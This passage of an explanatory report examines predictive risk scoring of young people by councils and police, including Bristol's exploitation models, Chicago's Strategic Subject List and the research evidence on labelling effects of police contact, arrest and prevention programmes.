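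The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026) describes a victim who came under suspicion. In March 2025 a man punched a 14-year-old boy outside his school, and the boy had a seizure. His mother says the police dropped the investigation and referred her son to social services because they suspected a gang was recruiting him. The exploitation models had been shut down almost two years earlier, so they cannot explain the referral, and the police may have had information they did not share with her. She could not check, because when she asked the council for her son's records, it told her he would have to send a letter of consent from his school email account.

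### What the scores were used for

Social workers used the scores to decide which children to help first. The database also gave Operation Topaz, the police team for sexual exploitation cases, a weekly list of children at heightened risk of such exploitation. The team compared this list with its own flags and drew up a "victim list", which it shared with other agencies every four weeks. In June 2020 the police area had more than 1,000 children identified as at heightened risk.

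The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* reports that safeguarding staff in schools could see the scores through an app. Insight Bristol also ranked schools by the risk among their pupils. The council used the rankings to allocate social care staff and other resources, and Insight Bristol considered using them to allocate police community support officers. That would have brought more police contact to pupils with low scores who attended schools ranked as high-risk.

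### The accuracy claims

The council and the developers published several impressive figures for the sexual exploitation model.

| Source | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Award application, 2019 | 69% | 94% |
| Developer's slides, March 2020 | 83% | 92% |
| Council analysis, September 2020 | "Very Strong" | "Very Strong" |
| Council reply to Big Brother Watch, 2021 | about 80% | not given |

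According to the award application, the team got the first pair of figures by running the model on the same Barnardo's group it had used for training. This tests only how well the model identifies children in its training data. Wilding and Burgess put that group at about 1,000 children. If so, the model identified 940 of them and flagged about 420 others. The team counted all 420 as children whose risk nobody had noticed before, so no flag could count as a mistake.

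The exercise was meant to find those 420 children, since Barnardo's already knew about the rest. Somebody would have had to look into their cases to find out how many were really at risk, and the application reports no such check. Hurfurt used the council's 80% figure to estimate that the model may have wrongly flagged 90 of the 450 children on its list in 2021. If the council calculated the 80% in the same way, the true number of wrongly flagged children could be far higher or lower.

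The council also told the national inquiry that the model was "mirroring" known victims rather than predicting who would become one. This description is fair but conflicts with the council's definition of precision, which was how accurately the model found children who "go on to be sexually exploited".

### When the police stopped using council data

Davies says that the model at first mostly flagged children whom social workers were already helping. Later, staff came to think it was wrong. Social Finance, a non-profit that reviewed the database in 2023 for Bristol and Somerset councils, traced the change to a decision by the police. The police wanted to score children the same way across their whole area, which covers five councils, but could not get data-sharing agreements with the other councils. They therefore dropped Bristol's data and used only their own.

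Insight Bristol had already made a smaller compromise of this kind when it retrained the model to cover Somerset as well as Bristol. It used only the indicators that both places collected, and admitted that this sacrificed some depth. With only police data left, the model had information on victims and suspects but not on school absence, time in care or family problems. A child who was being exploited but had never come to police attention would have looked much like any other child in its data.

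Staff told Social Finance that children they expected to see were missing from the results. One wrote that recent victims of sexual offences had lower scores than people who had committed burglaries. Another said that girls being criminally exploited did not come up because they "don't fit". One worker used to go through a list of 30 names, emailing colleagues and checking details, but gave up because it took too long.

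Losing the council's data is a plausible explanation for the decline of the sexual exploitation model. It is less convincing for the criminal exploitation model, which had only ever used police data, if the council's description is right. Researchers at Cardiff University had warned in 2018 that some of the variables could act as proxies for poverty, a common criticism. Removing the council's data removed many of these variables, including free school meals and rent arrears, but the score then depended entirely on whom the police had noticed.

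Council staff judged the models "not fit for operational use", and the council shut them down in May 2023. Social Finance called them the weakest element of the project. It had wanted to test them itself, but nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police seems to have kept records of why the models were dropped. The staff complaints are good evidence that people who knew the children had lost confidence in the scores, but they can't show how many children the models missed or wrongly flagged.

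### The Eticas review

Avon and Somerset Police built at least 23 models, many of them for crimes by adults. Wilding and Burgess obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of them, covering 2017 to 2024, and gave the data to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision. It also found that some performance measures shifted sharply, which it said was not typical of well-governed models.

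A model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10% for more than three years. If officers had visited 100 people it flagged, more than 90 would have had no burglary recorded against them in the period the model was predicting. Some of them may have committed burglaries that the police never solved. The model may still have been much better than chance. If one person in 500 is caught for burglary, a group in which one in ten is caught has 50 times the average risk. That might justify sending everyone in the group a leaflet about drug treatment, but hardly a police visit to each home.

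The police replied that they had never deployed the burglary model, and that an automated process had kept testing it against an old file. If so, the model's errors harmed nobody. But the reply makes the rest of the data harder to interpret, because the police say they left some other models unused too.

The model in the force's Offender Management App, which ranks known offenders, has much better precision. In the latest figures, from 2025, three in four people it flagged went on to offend, but it flagged only one in three of those who offended. For every 300 people who offended, it correctly flagged 100 and wrongly flagged about 33 others. High precision is easier here because the model seems to score only people linked to an offence in the past two years. Neither this figure nor the one for burglary can replace the missing test of the exploitation models, which were built to predict something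 else.

### Why equal averages do not rule out bias

The police released a screenshot of a "bias check app" that showed no significant difference between the average risk scores of white people and people of colour. Eticas objected that this comparison does not test whether a model produces discriminatory results.

Suppose 100 white people all score 20. Among 100 people of colour, 80 score 5 and 20 score 80. Both groups average 20, but with a cut-off of 50, the police would flag nobody in the first group and 20 people in the second.

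Even if two groups had identical scores, the flags could be much less reliable for one group. If 20 people were flagged in each group, and 15 offended in the first but only 5 in the second, the second group would have three times as many false flags. Average scores don't show this because they don't include what people did afterwards. Even calibrated scores would have different averages if the groups' recorded offending rates differed. Putting all people of colour in one category can also hide errors in opposite directions for, say, Black and Asian people.

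The force's other checks were hard for outsiders to assess. It told The Bristol Cable (2020) that it had noticed no ethnic bias and that it reviewed the accuracy of its models every quarter, but it did not publish the reviews. Its website says that a dedicated ethics group reviews each data science project, presumably to identify ethical issues. But the force told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue.

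### What an audit would need

Whittle, whose thesis examined three of the force's models, found no clear standard for evaluating predictive analytics in policing. Bristol's failures suggest what a sufficient audit of a children's risk model would have to include:

- the code, variables and training data for every version of the model, with the date of each change in its data sources;
- the scores as staff saw them at the time, so that auditors can compare them with what later happened to children outside the training data;
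- an independent look at a random sample of children the model did not flag, because a victim nobody has noticed will otherwise count as a correct "low risk" result;
- the numbers of correct flags, false flags and missed children at the cut-off staff really use, broken down by ethnicity, sex and poverty;
- a comparison with what staff already knew, and with a simple rule such as flagging every child who has gone missing twice;
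- a log of who saw each score, what they did about it and what happened to the child;
- a way for families to see a score and challenge it;
- auditors who are free to publish their findings, and a written reason for keeping the model or closing it.

The log would also help to show whether caseworkers respond to a high score in the same way for Black and white children. Samant, Horowitz and colleagues raise this question in *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a survey of American child welfare tools. If caseworkers respond differently, a fair model can still have unfair effects.

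The random sample is the hardest item to justify, because it means examining the lives of children nobody suspects are in danger. Reviewers could limit the intrusion by reading anonymised case files, although these would still miss abuse that no agency had recorded. Most of the other items take little effort if the developers plan for them, and can't be recreated later if they don't. Official *Guidance for developing data analytics tools explainers* already advises councils to publish information about a tool before they deploy it.

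### The case for the database

The database has a better record than the models. Social Finance found that it saved staff time and could lead to quicker responses to children in need. Staff made about 5,000 searches a month in 2020, according to Davies (2020). A social worker who can see that a child already has a youth justice worker can phone that person, and the family does not have to tell its story again. These benefits do not require a risk score. The council still runs the database without the exploitation models, though it has kept a model that predicts which young people will end up without education, work or training.

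Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol* web page reports the benefits that Social Finance found in its review but leaves out the review's criticism of the risk models. Readers could easily conclude that the review endorsed the whole project.

Davies also says the scores did little harm, because his staff didn't understand or value them and so didn't rely on them. The council says analytics never replaced professional judgement. But when the team applied for an award in 2019, it wrote that the scores had played "a key role" in getting support to families, in a year when 243 cases went to key workers. Without a log of decisions, nobody can tell which account is closer to the truth, since the team had a reason to exaggerate the scores' influence in 2019 and Davies has a reason to play it down now.

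Even if Davies is right about his own staff, the police and other agencies also received the lists. If nobody relied on the scores, it is hard to see what justified using such sensitive data to produce them for about seven years. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, called it "deeply concerning" that staff had used tools they did not fully understand or trust. She asked for national standards and independent oversight. These matter beyond Bristol because the Ministry of Justice now plans to use machine learning to find children at risk of offending.

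### Hackney and Ramsey County

Hackney Council in London tested a similar idea with the software company Xantura. The Early Help Profiling System used data such as records of school exclusions, domestic abuse and youth offending to alert social workers to children at risk of maltreatment. Community Care reported that the council hoped to reach some families before they had contact with any agency.

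Hackney Council did not tell families about the system because it thought telling them could undermine the work. It also kept the list of data sources secret at Xantura's request. In Hackney Citizen's *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families*, Alexandra Runswick of the campaign group Unlock Democracy objected that commercial secrecy should not override democratic accountability. The local Liberal Democrats supported the aim of finding vulnerable children but said people had a right to know how the council used their data.

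Hackney council ended its pilot in 2019 because the data were more limited and less reliable than it had expected and the results were not useful enough to justify more spending, according to Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019). The system had cost £361,400 and identified seven children who needed early help and were previously unknown to the council. That is about £52,000 for each child, roughly what a council manager had said it cost to keep a child in care for a year. An earlier report that 80% of the alerts were valid may well have been true, but an alert about a family that social workers already know is of little use. Hackney did at least run the system alongside its normal work without acting on the alerts, so it could judge the results before anyone intervened in a family because of them.

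In 2018, Ramsey County, Minnesota, the city of Saint Paul and its public schools agreed to share data and identify children at risk of entering the youth justice system, but opponents stopped the plan before it produced any scores. According to the Twin Cities Innovation Alliance, a group that opposed the plan, the partners would have included child protection, the police and the county prosecutor's office. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that the county argued prevention was both kinder and cheaper, since a year of school cost $10,258 per child and a year in custody cost $48,877. The city council, county board and school board unanimously approved the agreement.

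More than 20 organisations formed the Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm. According to Dignity in Schools' *Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm Celebrates Hard Won Victory*, they argued that the scores would profile children and that predictive technology cannot be separated from human bias. They had a specific reason to distrust school records, because in 2017 the state's human rights department identified 43 school districts for discriminating against students of colour in suspensions, as Minnesota Women's Press' *When Data Is Misused* recounts. A model trained on suspensions could have passed the effects of that discrimination on to the police and prosecutors.

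The county attorney, John Choi, defended the aim of reducing racial gaps but said he would welcome a way to do it without predictive analytics, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Ramsey County's big data plans come under fire as profiling*. In January 2019 the partners dissolved the agreement. They never built the model, so nobody knows whether it would have been as biased as its opponents feared or as useful as the county hoped. The objection to giving prosecutors a role did not depend on the model's accuracy. The partners planned a new arrangement, according to CBS News, and the coalition asked for residents to be formal partners in designing it.

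## What police contact and official labels do to young people

Critics of risk scores and target lists often argue that official attention can itself push a young person towards crime. This claim comes from labelling theory, which Frank Tannenbaum put forward in 1938 and Edwin Lemert developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Restivo and Lanier quote Tannenbaum's summary that the "person becomes the thing he is described as being". Lemert regarded most teenage rule-breaking as normal and called it primary deviance. If adults respond by treating a boy as a delinquent, that treatment may lead him to commit further offences, which Lemert called secondary deviance.

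Deterrence theory predicts the opposite, that a boy whom the police have caught once will stop offending because he expects them to catch him again. Both theories could be right about different boys, in which case the average effect of an arrest might be close to zero.

### How a label could do harm

Bersani (2022) lists studies that link arrest to less schooling and work, weaker social networks and closer surveillance. A label might harm young people in any of these ways, or by changing how they see themselves.

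- Self-image: a boy may come to think of himself as a criminal. The adults around him may think so too, and *The Effect of Labeling upon Youths in the Juvenile Justice System* describes Tannenbaum's view that people do not believe a delinquent even when he is good.
- School and work: an arrest can cost him a school place or put off an employer, which leaves him with less to lose. *Labeling, Life Chances, and Adult Crime* reports that official intervention in youth led to more crime in early adulthood, partly through its effects on education and employment.
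- Friends: other families may keep their children away from him, while courts and programmes introduce him to other offenders.
- Closer watching: officers who know his name may arrest him for things they would overlook in somebody else.

Closer police attention can lengthen a boy's record without changing his behaviour, so researchers need self-reports as well as official records. Most studies have used only official records, as Boers, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Short-Term Impact of Formal Controls on Subsequent Offending*.

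The other difficulty is selection. The boys police arrest have usually offended more than others and often have more trouble at home and at school, so many of them would have gone on offending anyway. A simple comparison of arrested and unarrested boys will make arrest look harmful even if it has no effect.

### Trials of prosecution against diversion

Random assignment is the best way to deal with selection bias, because it makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2013) reviewed 29 randomized trials with 7,304 young people, most of them accused of less serious offences. Each trial compared formal processing, which leads towards a court's finding of guilt and a sentence, with diversion. In about half the trials, diversion included a service such as family counselling. In the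 others, officials only warned the young people or released them to their parents.

More of the young people who went through formal processing reoffended than of those who did not. At the first follow-up the difference was 0.11 standard deviations, roughly the gap between 50% reoffending and 55 or 56%, and was not quite statistically significant. By the longest follow-up it had grown to 0.15 standard deviations and was significant. The trials are therefore good evidence that prosecuting young people for minor offences does not reduce crime, and fairly good evidence that it increases it.

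The trials are weaker evidence about why formal processing leads to worse official records. Only five trials asked young people about their own offending. Those who were formally processed again did worse, by 0.15 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.40 worse to 0.10 better. Part of the harm seen in official records could therefore come from closer watching of young people who have been formally processed.

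Some of diversion's advantage may also come from the help that accompanied it. The share of young people who reoffended was 0.16 standard deviations higher after processing than after diversion with a service, but only 0.04 higher than after release without a service. However, young people released without a service committed fewer offences than those who were processed, by 0.36 standard deviations, though that result comes from only three trials.

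About three-quarters of the trials date from before 1990, and they cannot show what would happen if police diverted young people accused of serious violence. Petrosino and colleagues suggest expanding diversion for shoplifters, where the evidence is stronger. They also warn against "net-widening", which means putting children through a diversion programme when officials would otherwise have left them alone. This warning applies directly to risk scores. If a child who has committed no offence is sent to a police-run programme because of a score, the child has not avoided a prosecution, so these trials give no reason to expect a benefit.

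### Studies of arrest

Researchers can rarely assign arrests at random, so most studies of arrest use matching. They estimate each young person's chance of arrest from facts such as earlier offending, friends, family and school. They then compare those whom police arrested with others who had a similar chance but no arrest. Matching accounts for existing differences between the two groups only as far as the measured facts capture them.

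Boers and his co-authors used this method in Peterborough, England, and Duisburg, Germany. They had more than 50 facts about each young person at about age 14, including self-reported offending. They looked at who had official contact over an offence at about 15, then checked both self-reports and official records at about 16. The table shows the estimated effect of contact in percentage points, with 89% confidence intervals.

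| | Peterborough | Duisburg |
|---|---|---|
| Young people in the study | 690 | 2,117 |
| With official contact at about 15 | 37 | 88 |
| Effect on share reporting any offence a year later | +3.7 (−4.1 to 12.1) | +1.7 (−9.5 to 10.9) |
| Effect on share with new official contact | +22.7 (16.4 to 27.6) | +15.2 (8.6 to 18.9) |

Official contact had little detectable effect on how much offending young people reported, but it greatly increased their chance of further official contact. The numbers are small: a difference of 22.7 percentage points among 37 people is about eight people. The estimated effect on offending was also larger under some other ways of matching the Peterborough group. But the pattern was similar in two countries with different justice systems.

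Selection could explain part of this result. The researchers matched boys on offending at 14, so they could have paired a boy who began offending seriously at 15 with one who did not. But if that were the main explanation, his self-reported offending at 16 should have been clearly higher too. A better alternative is that some boys are easier to catch, perhaps because they offend in public or with friends whom police already know. Such boys would keep having official contact even if officers paid them no special attention.

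Liberman, Kirk and Kim (2014) found a similar gap in Chicago in *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests*. Of 1,249 young people, 58 had their first arrest during the study, and the researchers matched 43 of these to 126 others with similar personal, family, peer and neighbourhood characteristics. Arrest increased both later offending and later arrest, but the effect on later arrest was much larger and mostly independent of any change in offending. They call this effect on later arrest "secondary sanctioning", to distinguish it from Lemert's secondary deviance.

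Dealing with a child informally, through diversion, may spare the child a conviction but may not prevent secondary sanctioning, because the police still know who the child is. About three-quarters of the young people with official contact in Peterborough, and four-fifths in Duisburg, had received diversion, yet their chance of new contact still rose. Boers and colleagues also cite American research in which arrest roughly tripled the risk of another arrest, and a court case raised that risk only slightly more than informal handling did.

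Evidence from Scotland suggests that how far young people go into the system also matters. McAra and McVie (2007), in *Youth Justice?*, used matched comparisons from a long-running study of about 4,300 young people in Edinburgh. They found that agencies kept recycling the same kinds of young people through the system while some other serious offenders escaped attention. Those who went deepest into the system were the least likely to stop offending. This fits labelling theory, but selection is also hardest to rule out here, because officials presumably take a case further when something about the child worries them, and the researchers' data may not record it.

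Other results are mixed. *Under the Radar or Under Arrest (2019)* compares 532 boys who had been arrested with 99 who had not. Over six months, self-reported offending fell among the arrested boys whom officials treated most leniently and stayed the same among boys with no arrest. The mild response may have deterred them, but police tend to catch boys when they are offending most, so some fall was likely anyway, as it was after police listed people in New South Wales.

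*Does it Take a School?*, a South Korean study, found more violence in the first two years after a first arrest but not in the third, and no harm to schooling. It suggests that tolerant schools may protect young people from the effects of a label. If so, the harm from an arrest depends partly on how teachers respond to it.

Arrest therefore seems to make another arrest more likely in most of the places researchers have studied. It is much less certain that arrest also makes young people commit more crime. Boers and his co-authors note that most studies find no significant effect on offending, and that the rest more often find an increase than a decrease.

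### Police stops

Stops are much milder than arrests but are a more common result of being on a police list. In *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops* (2019), Del Toro, Lloyd and colleagues surveyed 645 boys, mostly Black or Latino, at six high schools in heavily policed parts of a city in the southern United States. The boys were about 15 at the start and answered questions every six months for two school years. Police stopped 40% of them on foot at least once.

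Boys who reported more stops in one survey reported more delinquency 6, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers allowed for earlier delinquency. The association was stronger for younger boys. The researchers estimated that each stop predicted a small rise in delinquency of 0.10 standard deviations six months later, and that five or more stops predicted a sizable rise of 0.50. These per-stop estimates are rough because their standardized coefficient measures the effect of a typical difference between boys in how often police stop them, not the effect of one stop.

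Because the surveys were repeated, the researchers could check whether delinquency led to stops rather than the other way round. They found no significant link from delinquency to later stops, and boys who reported little or no delinquency were just as likely to be stopped in the next six months. This suggests that the stops were not simply a response to bad behaviour. But in a simpler version of the analysis, the link only narrowly missed significance, so it may still exist.

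Stops also predicted distress, such as anxiety and low mood, and distress predicted delinquency, but distress explained only a small part of the association between stops and delinquency. The rest could come from other effects of being labelled, or from something the surveys didn't measure, such as new friends who both attracted police attention and encouraged a boy to offend.

Missing data are another weakness of the study. The researchers excluded 637 boys who had answered too few questions, and only about a quarter of the remaining 645 took part in all four surveys. Boys who left after the first survey had reported more stops and more delinquency than those who stayed. Del Toro and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate conservative, but they could not measure how stops affected the boys who left.

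Comparing siblings helps separate the effects of police contact from those of family background, because siblings usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood. Del Toro and Roman (2023), in *Police Contact Predicts Differences within Siblings' Life-Course Outcomes*, found that police contact still predicted differences between siblings. This makes it harder to attribute the results to poverty or bad parenting alone, but it does not rule out that police stopped one brother because he was already behaving worse than the other.

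### Policing and school results

Researchers can avoid comparing individual boys by studying places where policing suddenly changed. From 2004, New York's police sent about 1,500 recent academy graduates into "impact zones", high-crime areas where commanders encouraged them to make many stops and arrest people for minor offences. Stops in a zone rose by about a third. The police added, moved and removed zones roughly every six months until 2012.

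Legewie and Fagan (2019), in *Aggressive Policing and the Educational Performance of Minority Youth*, used those changes to estimate the effect on more than 250,000 pupils aged 9 to 15. Suppose one area becomes a zone in 2006 and a similar area becomes one in 2009. If test scores in the first area fall in 2006 relative to the second, and scores in the two areas had moved together until then, the policing is a likely cause. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any stable difference between areas. They also compared pupils with their own earlier results and adjusted for recent crime.

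For Black boys aged 15, a school year in an impact zone lowered English scores by 0.15 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between Black and white pupils. The effect was smaller at 12 and absent at 9 and 10. Black girls and Hispanic pupils of either sex showed no clear effect. Scores had not begun to fall in the two years before an area became a zone, which is evidence that the police had not picked areas already in decline.

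Rising crime seems unlikely to explain the zones' effect on pupils' scores. Violent crime was almost 10% higher than in comparison areas just before a zone began, but it fell to about 5% below them once the officers arrived, which should have helped pupils. Violent crime also lowered scores for both girls and boys, while the zones mainly affected the group police stopped most.

The figure for 15-year-olds needs some caution. The tests end at eighth grade, when most American pupils are 13 or 14, so many of the 15-year-olds had probably repeated a year and may have been unusually vulnerable. But the effect was also substantial among boys of 13 and 14, so the finding does not depend on the 15-year-olds.

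It is less clear how the policing lowered scores. Attendance among older Black boys fell by only about one day a year, and their attitudes to school did not change. Legewie and Fagan had no data on stress or fear. They measured the effect of living in a zone, so their results do not show what happened to the boys whom officers stopped. Some of the harm may have reached boys who only saw or heard about the stops.

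A defender of the policy could reasonably weigh the fall in violent crime against the lost learning. But Legewie and Fagan cite an earlier evaluation which found that the extra officers helped reduce crime while the stops themselves contributed little. If that is right, the city could have kept much of the benefit with far fewer stops.

### Being known to the police in Melbourne

Weber's *'You're going to be in the system forever'* reports what young people said about repeated police attention in Greater Dandenong and Casey, in Melbourne's south-east. It draws on four focus groups with 33 young people of Pacific Islander and South Sudanese backgrounds, interviews with five more, and group interviews with 19 adults. The title is what one young man said police had told him.

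Several participants said that police attention made it harder to stop offending. One said of officers, "they are trying to judge you on your past". Youth workers described a teenager whom police used pepper spray to arrest in front of his classmates, over a minor charge from a year earlier. His youth worker said the course he was taking had been his only experience of success. A community worker who had offended when young, and had since completed several degrees, said police still pulled him over occasionally.

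Some young people responded to stops with defiance and others tried to placate the officer, but the most common response was to avoid the police altogether, even when they needed help. Young people who avoid the police may not report being robbed.

These accounts are good evidence of how the stops felt and how they could do harm, but not of how often they did. Weber found participants partly through youth workers, who are likely to know the young people with the worst experiences, and did not compare the participants with similar young people whom police left alone.

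Weber also interviewed six members of Victoria Police. In the Border Crossing Observatory's *Policing Internal Borders* (2020), a short companion to the report, a senior officer describes a tool that estimates how many crimes a 15-year-old will commit before he turns 21, with "95% accuracy". A forecast of a number can be close without being exact, so the 95% figure means little unless the police say how close a forecast had to be to count as accurate. A high percentage can also be easy to reach, as the New South Wales models showed.

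The police put young people with records into two groups, "youth network offenders" and a "core" group with more charges. To count as core, a child aged 10 to 14 needed at least 20 charges, a 15- to 17-year-old 30 and an 18- to 22-year-old 60. These thresholds are high, so the core group had serious records. But the thresholds are based on charges, not convictions, and a boy whom officers watch closely will collect charges faster than one they ignore.

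Police used a separate system to identify children "at risk" of offending, based on family circumstances, missing-person reports and police contacts. The senior officer said such children might have committed no crime but "have been checked at midnight a couple of times". The officer also said the system worked less well for newer immigrant communities, because they reported less family violence and fewer missing children. To fill the gap, police looked at how often young people from those communities were checked on the street with known offenders. A South Sudanese boy could therefore become more likely to be labelled "at risk" because an officer had stopped him while he was walking with a friend who was a known offender.

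The label could lead to an offer of support, while the core group got intensive monitoring. Weber notes that an American violence-prevention network recommends almost the opposite. It advises concentrating help on the most prolific offenders and using as little police intervention as possible with young people on the edges of a group.

### What a flag leads to

These studies measured the effects of stops, arrests, prosecution and patrols, not the effects of risk scores. Whether their findings are evidence against using a particular score depends on what people do after seeing it.

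| Action after a flag | Evidence of harm to young people |
|---|---|
| Prosecution for a minor offence instead of diversion | Shown, though small: randomized trials |
| Arrest | Shown for later arrests, mixed for offending: matched studies |
| Saturating an area with stops | Shown for older Black boys' school results: New York |
| Repeated stops of one boy | Probable: repeated surveys, but selection remains possible |
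| Repeated home visits and late-night checks | Distress well documented, effect on offending inferred |
| Telling a school, landlord or other agency | Inferred from labelling theory |
| Calculating a score that nobody sees | No evidence of harm through labelling |

The evidence of harm is strongest for stops and prosecutions, which a police force could carry out without any score. Defenders of scoring can fairly reply that the fault lies with those actions, and that a force could change them and keep the score. A score that stays in a researcher's file cannot change how a boy sees himself, make his teacher wary of him or bring an officer to his door. An offer of help is also different from a stop, although well-intentioned help can still do harm.

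The reply works only if the score stays separate from enforcement. In Bristol, police and other agencies received lists from a system built around helping children. In New South Wales, officers appear to have stopped some young people largely because they were on a list. An officer who sees "high risk" beside a boy's name may also treat an ordinary encounter as dangerous, though this is a plausible inference that has not been tested.

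Victoria's thresholds would allow a kind of test that was impossible in New South Wales, where selection was loose. Researchers could compare 16-year-olds who have 28 or 29 charges with those who have 30 or 31 and therefore carry the "core" label. They would have to ask the boys about their offending as well as count their arrests.

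## Trials of prevention aimed at people judged high-risk

Supporters of youth risk scores mostly want agencies to use them to offer help, but the oldest trial of such help suggests that it can do harm. That trial, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, began in Massachusetts in 1935. *The Longitudinal-Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending* (Welsh, 2025) describes it as the first randomized controlled trial in criminology.

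### The Cambridge-Somerville study

The founders wanted to know whether steady support from a friendly adult could keep boys in two industrial cities out of crime. A committee rated how likely each boy was to become delinquent. McCord points out in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts* (1990) that the sample also included well-behaved boys, so it was not purely high-risk.

Staff matched the boys in pairs on characteristics such as age, background and predicted delinquency, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. The 325 boys chosen got family guidance and medical and academic help, among other services, according to *A Follow-up Report on the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* (McCord and McCord, 1959). The support lasted about five years on average. The study later dropped some pairs, which left 506 boys. They were 5 to 13 years old, with a median age of 10.5, according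 to the study's *Cohort Profile*.

Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no difference in criminal behaviour between the two groups, Northeastern Global News reports. In the 1970s Joan McCord traced records for 494 of the men, by then mostly in their forties. About the same number in each group had a criminal record. But among the men with a record, 78% of those who had received help had committed at least two crimes, compared with 67% of those who had not. The men who had received help were also more likely to have had alcoholism, mental illness or heart trouble, and to have died before age 35.

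The significant differences all went against the boys who got help. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so a few differences would have turned up by chance, but those should go in both directions. The programme may or may not have harmed the boys, but it is very unlikely to have done them much good. Welsh later led a fourth follow-up, when most of the men had died, and found no lasting difference in mortality.

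McCord suggested several explanations. The boys may have come to depend on their counsellors, or the programme may have raised hopes that were not met in adult life. The boys may also have concluded from being chosen for help that something was wrong with them, which would be a labelling effect without any police involvement.

In later work she and her colleagues focused on summer camps. Boys whom the programme had sent to camp more than once did much worse than their matched partners, perhaps because boys at camp encouraged each other to misbehave. This explanation is probably the most convincing, but counsellors chose who went to camp and may have picked boys who were already getting into trouble. If the boys did influence each other this way, an agency that uses a score to fill a group with high-risk boys could leave them worse off.

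About two-thirds of the men who had received help said it had done them good, so without a control group the study would have looked like a success.

### What the Turnaround figure leaves out

In the British government's Turnaround programme, youth justice teams in England and Wales support children at risk of offending. The government promotes the programme by reporting that 7% of these children later received a caution or sentence, but the figure has no comparison group.

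If 12% of the same children would have received one without Turnaround, the programme prevented five cases for every 100 children. If 7% would have, it changed nothing, and if only 4% would have, it did harm. The government would report 7% in all three cases, so that figure alone doesn't show whether the programme worked.

The figure would probably be low even if the programme did nothing. Few children ever get a caution or sentence, and teams often take children on just after an incident, when their behaviour is likely to improve anyway. Families who accept help may also be coping better than families who refuse it. Turnaround may still work. If more children qualify than the teams can support, a lottery for places would allow a fair comparison between children who get support and children who don't.

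A badly chosen comparison group can also mislead. People who complete a programme are usually those with the most settled lives, so they may have been less likely to be arrested anyway. *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm* describes a study of a Chicago outreach programme in which people who completed it were 73% less likely to be arrested for a violent crime, but taking part was not associated with a lower risk of being shot.

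### Chicago's first list

Chicago's police drew up the first version of their Strategic Subject List in March 2013, naming 426 people. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated it for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. The people listed were on average 22.6 years old at their latest arrest, and 96% were male.

The model predicted who would be murdered using only two facts about each person. The first was how many people arrested with that person later became homicide victims. The second was the same count for people arrested with any of the person's co-arrestees. The model counted links from the past five years and gave more weight to recent ones. For people with many links, the formula gave risks thousands of times the average. The developers did not trust these figures, so they capped the risk at 500 times the average.

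Even the cap was far above the actual homicide rate, as three of the 426 people (0.7%) were murdered in the next year. That is nearly 50 times the citywide rate, though with so few deaths the true multiple could be quite different. Saunders and her colleagues give a multiple of 233, but they compare the group with residents who had no criminal record.

Police headquarters gave the names to district commanders with almost no guidance on what to do about them. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in about two-thirds of those presentations. The advice senior officers gave included finding ways to detain listed people for longer. Most districts only told officers to contact listed people, either by visiting them at home or by approaching them when they saw them. In one of the 22 districts, the commander or a deputy visited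 listed people with someone from a non-profit and warned them they were in danger.

The police refused to choose people for the list at random. Some people with high scores were still left off, because each district was supposed to list its top 20 and headquarters also used its own intelligence. The researchers weighted this group to resemble the people on the list and compared the two groups over a year.

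People on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed. Officers recorded contact with more of them. They were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall, but their odds of arrest for a shooting were 2.9 times as high.

This last result rests on nine arrests among the people listed and five in the comparison group. The police's explanation was that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. Saunders and colleagues think this may have helped solve some shootings. If so, the police were using a list of likely victims as a list of suspects. But headquarters may also have chosen people it already suspected of violence, who might have been arrested for shootings even without the list.

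After the list appeared, homicides across the city fell by about four a month. But they had already been falling, and when the researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date in any of the previous six months, they found even larger drops. The list was unlikely to have changed the city's total much, because so few of the year's victims were on it. The evaluation is good evidence that giving officers a list achieves little by itself, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a proper prevention programme would have worked for the same people.

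### How the list grew and closed

By the time RAND published its evaluation, the police were using the fifth version of the model and had expanded it to cover far more people. In July 2018 they had scores for 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Everyone arrested in the four years before a calculation got a score, even if the arrest had nothing to do with violence, but shooting victims who had never been arrested did not.

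All officers could look up the scores. In March 2015 the police also began to mention them in arrest reports, and they sometimes sent the scores to prosecutors. District commanders could use a score to help select people for tougher prosecution. Few people seem to have understood what the scores meant. One commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records identified 16% as confirmed members.

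The Chicago Office of Inspector General judged the scores unreliable, partly because the police did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. A young man could have stayed out of trouble for more than two years without lowering his score. Younger people also tended to score higher, so an old score may have overstated the risk of someone who had since grown older.

The police closed the programme on 1 November 2019, probably because their federal grant had ended a month earlier and they had no plan for continuing without it. They had not even obtained the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology, which had built it. They do not seem to have decided that prediction had failed.

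### READI Chicago

The trial of READI Chicago, a programme of paid work and therapy, is a much better test of whether acting on predictions can reduce violence. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, 2023) randomly assigned 2,456 men either to be offered a place or to a control group that could seek help elsewhere.

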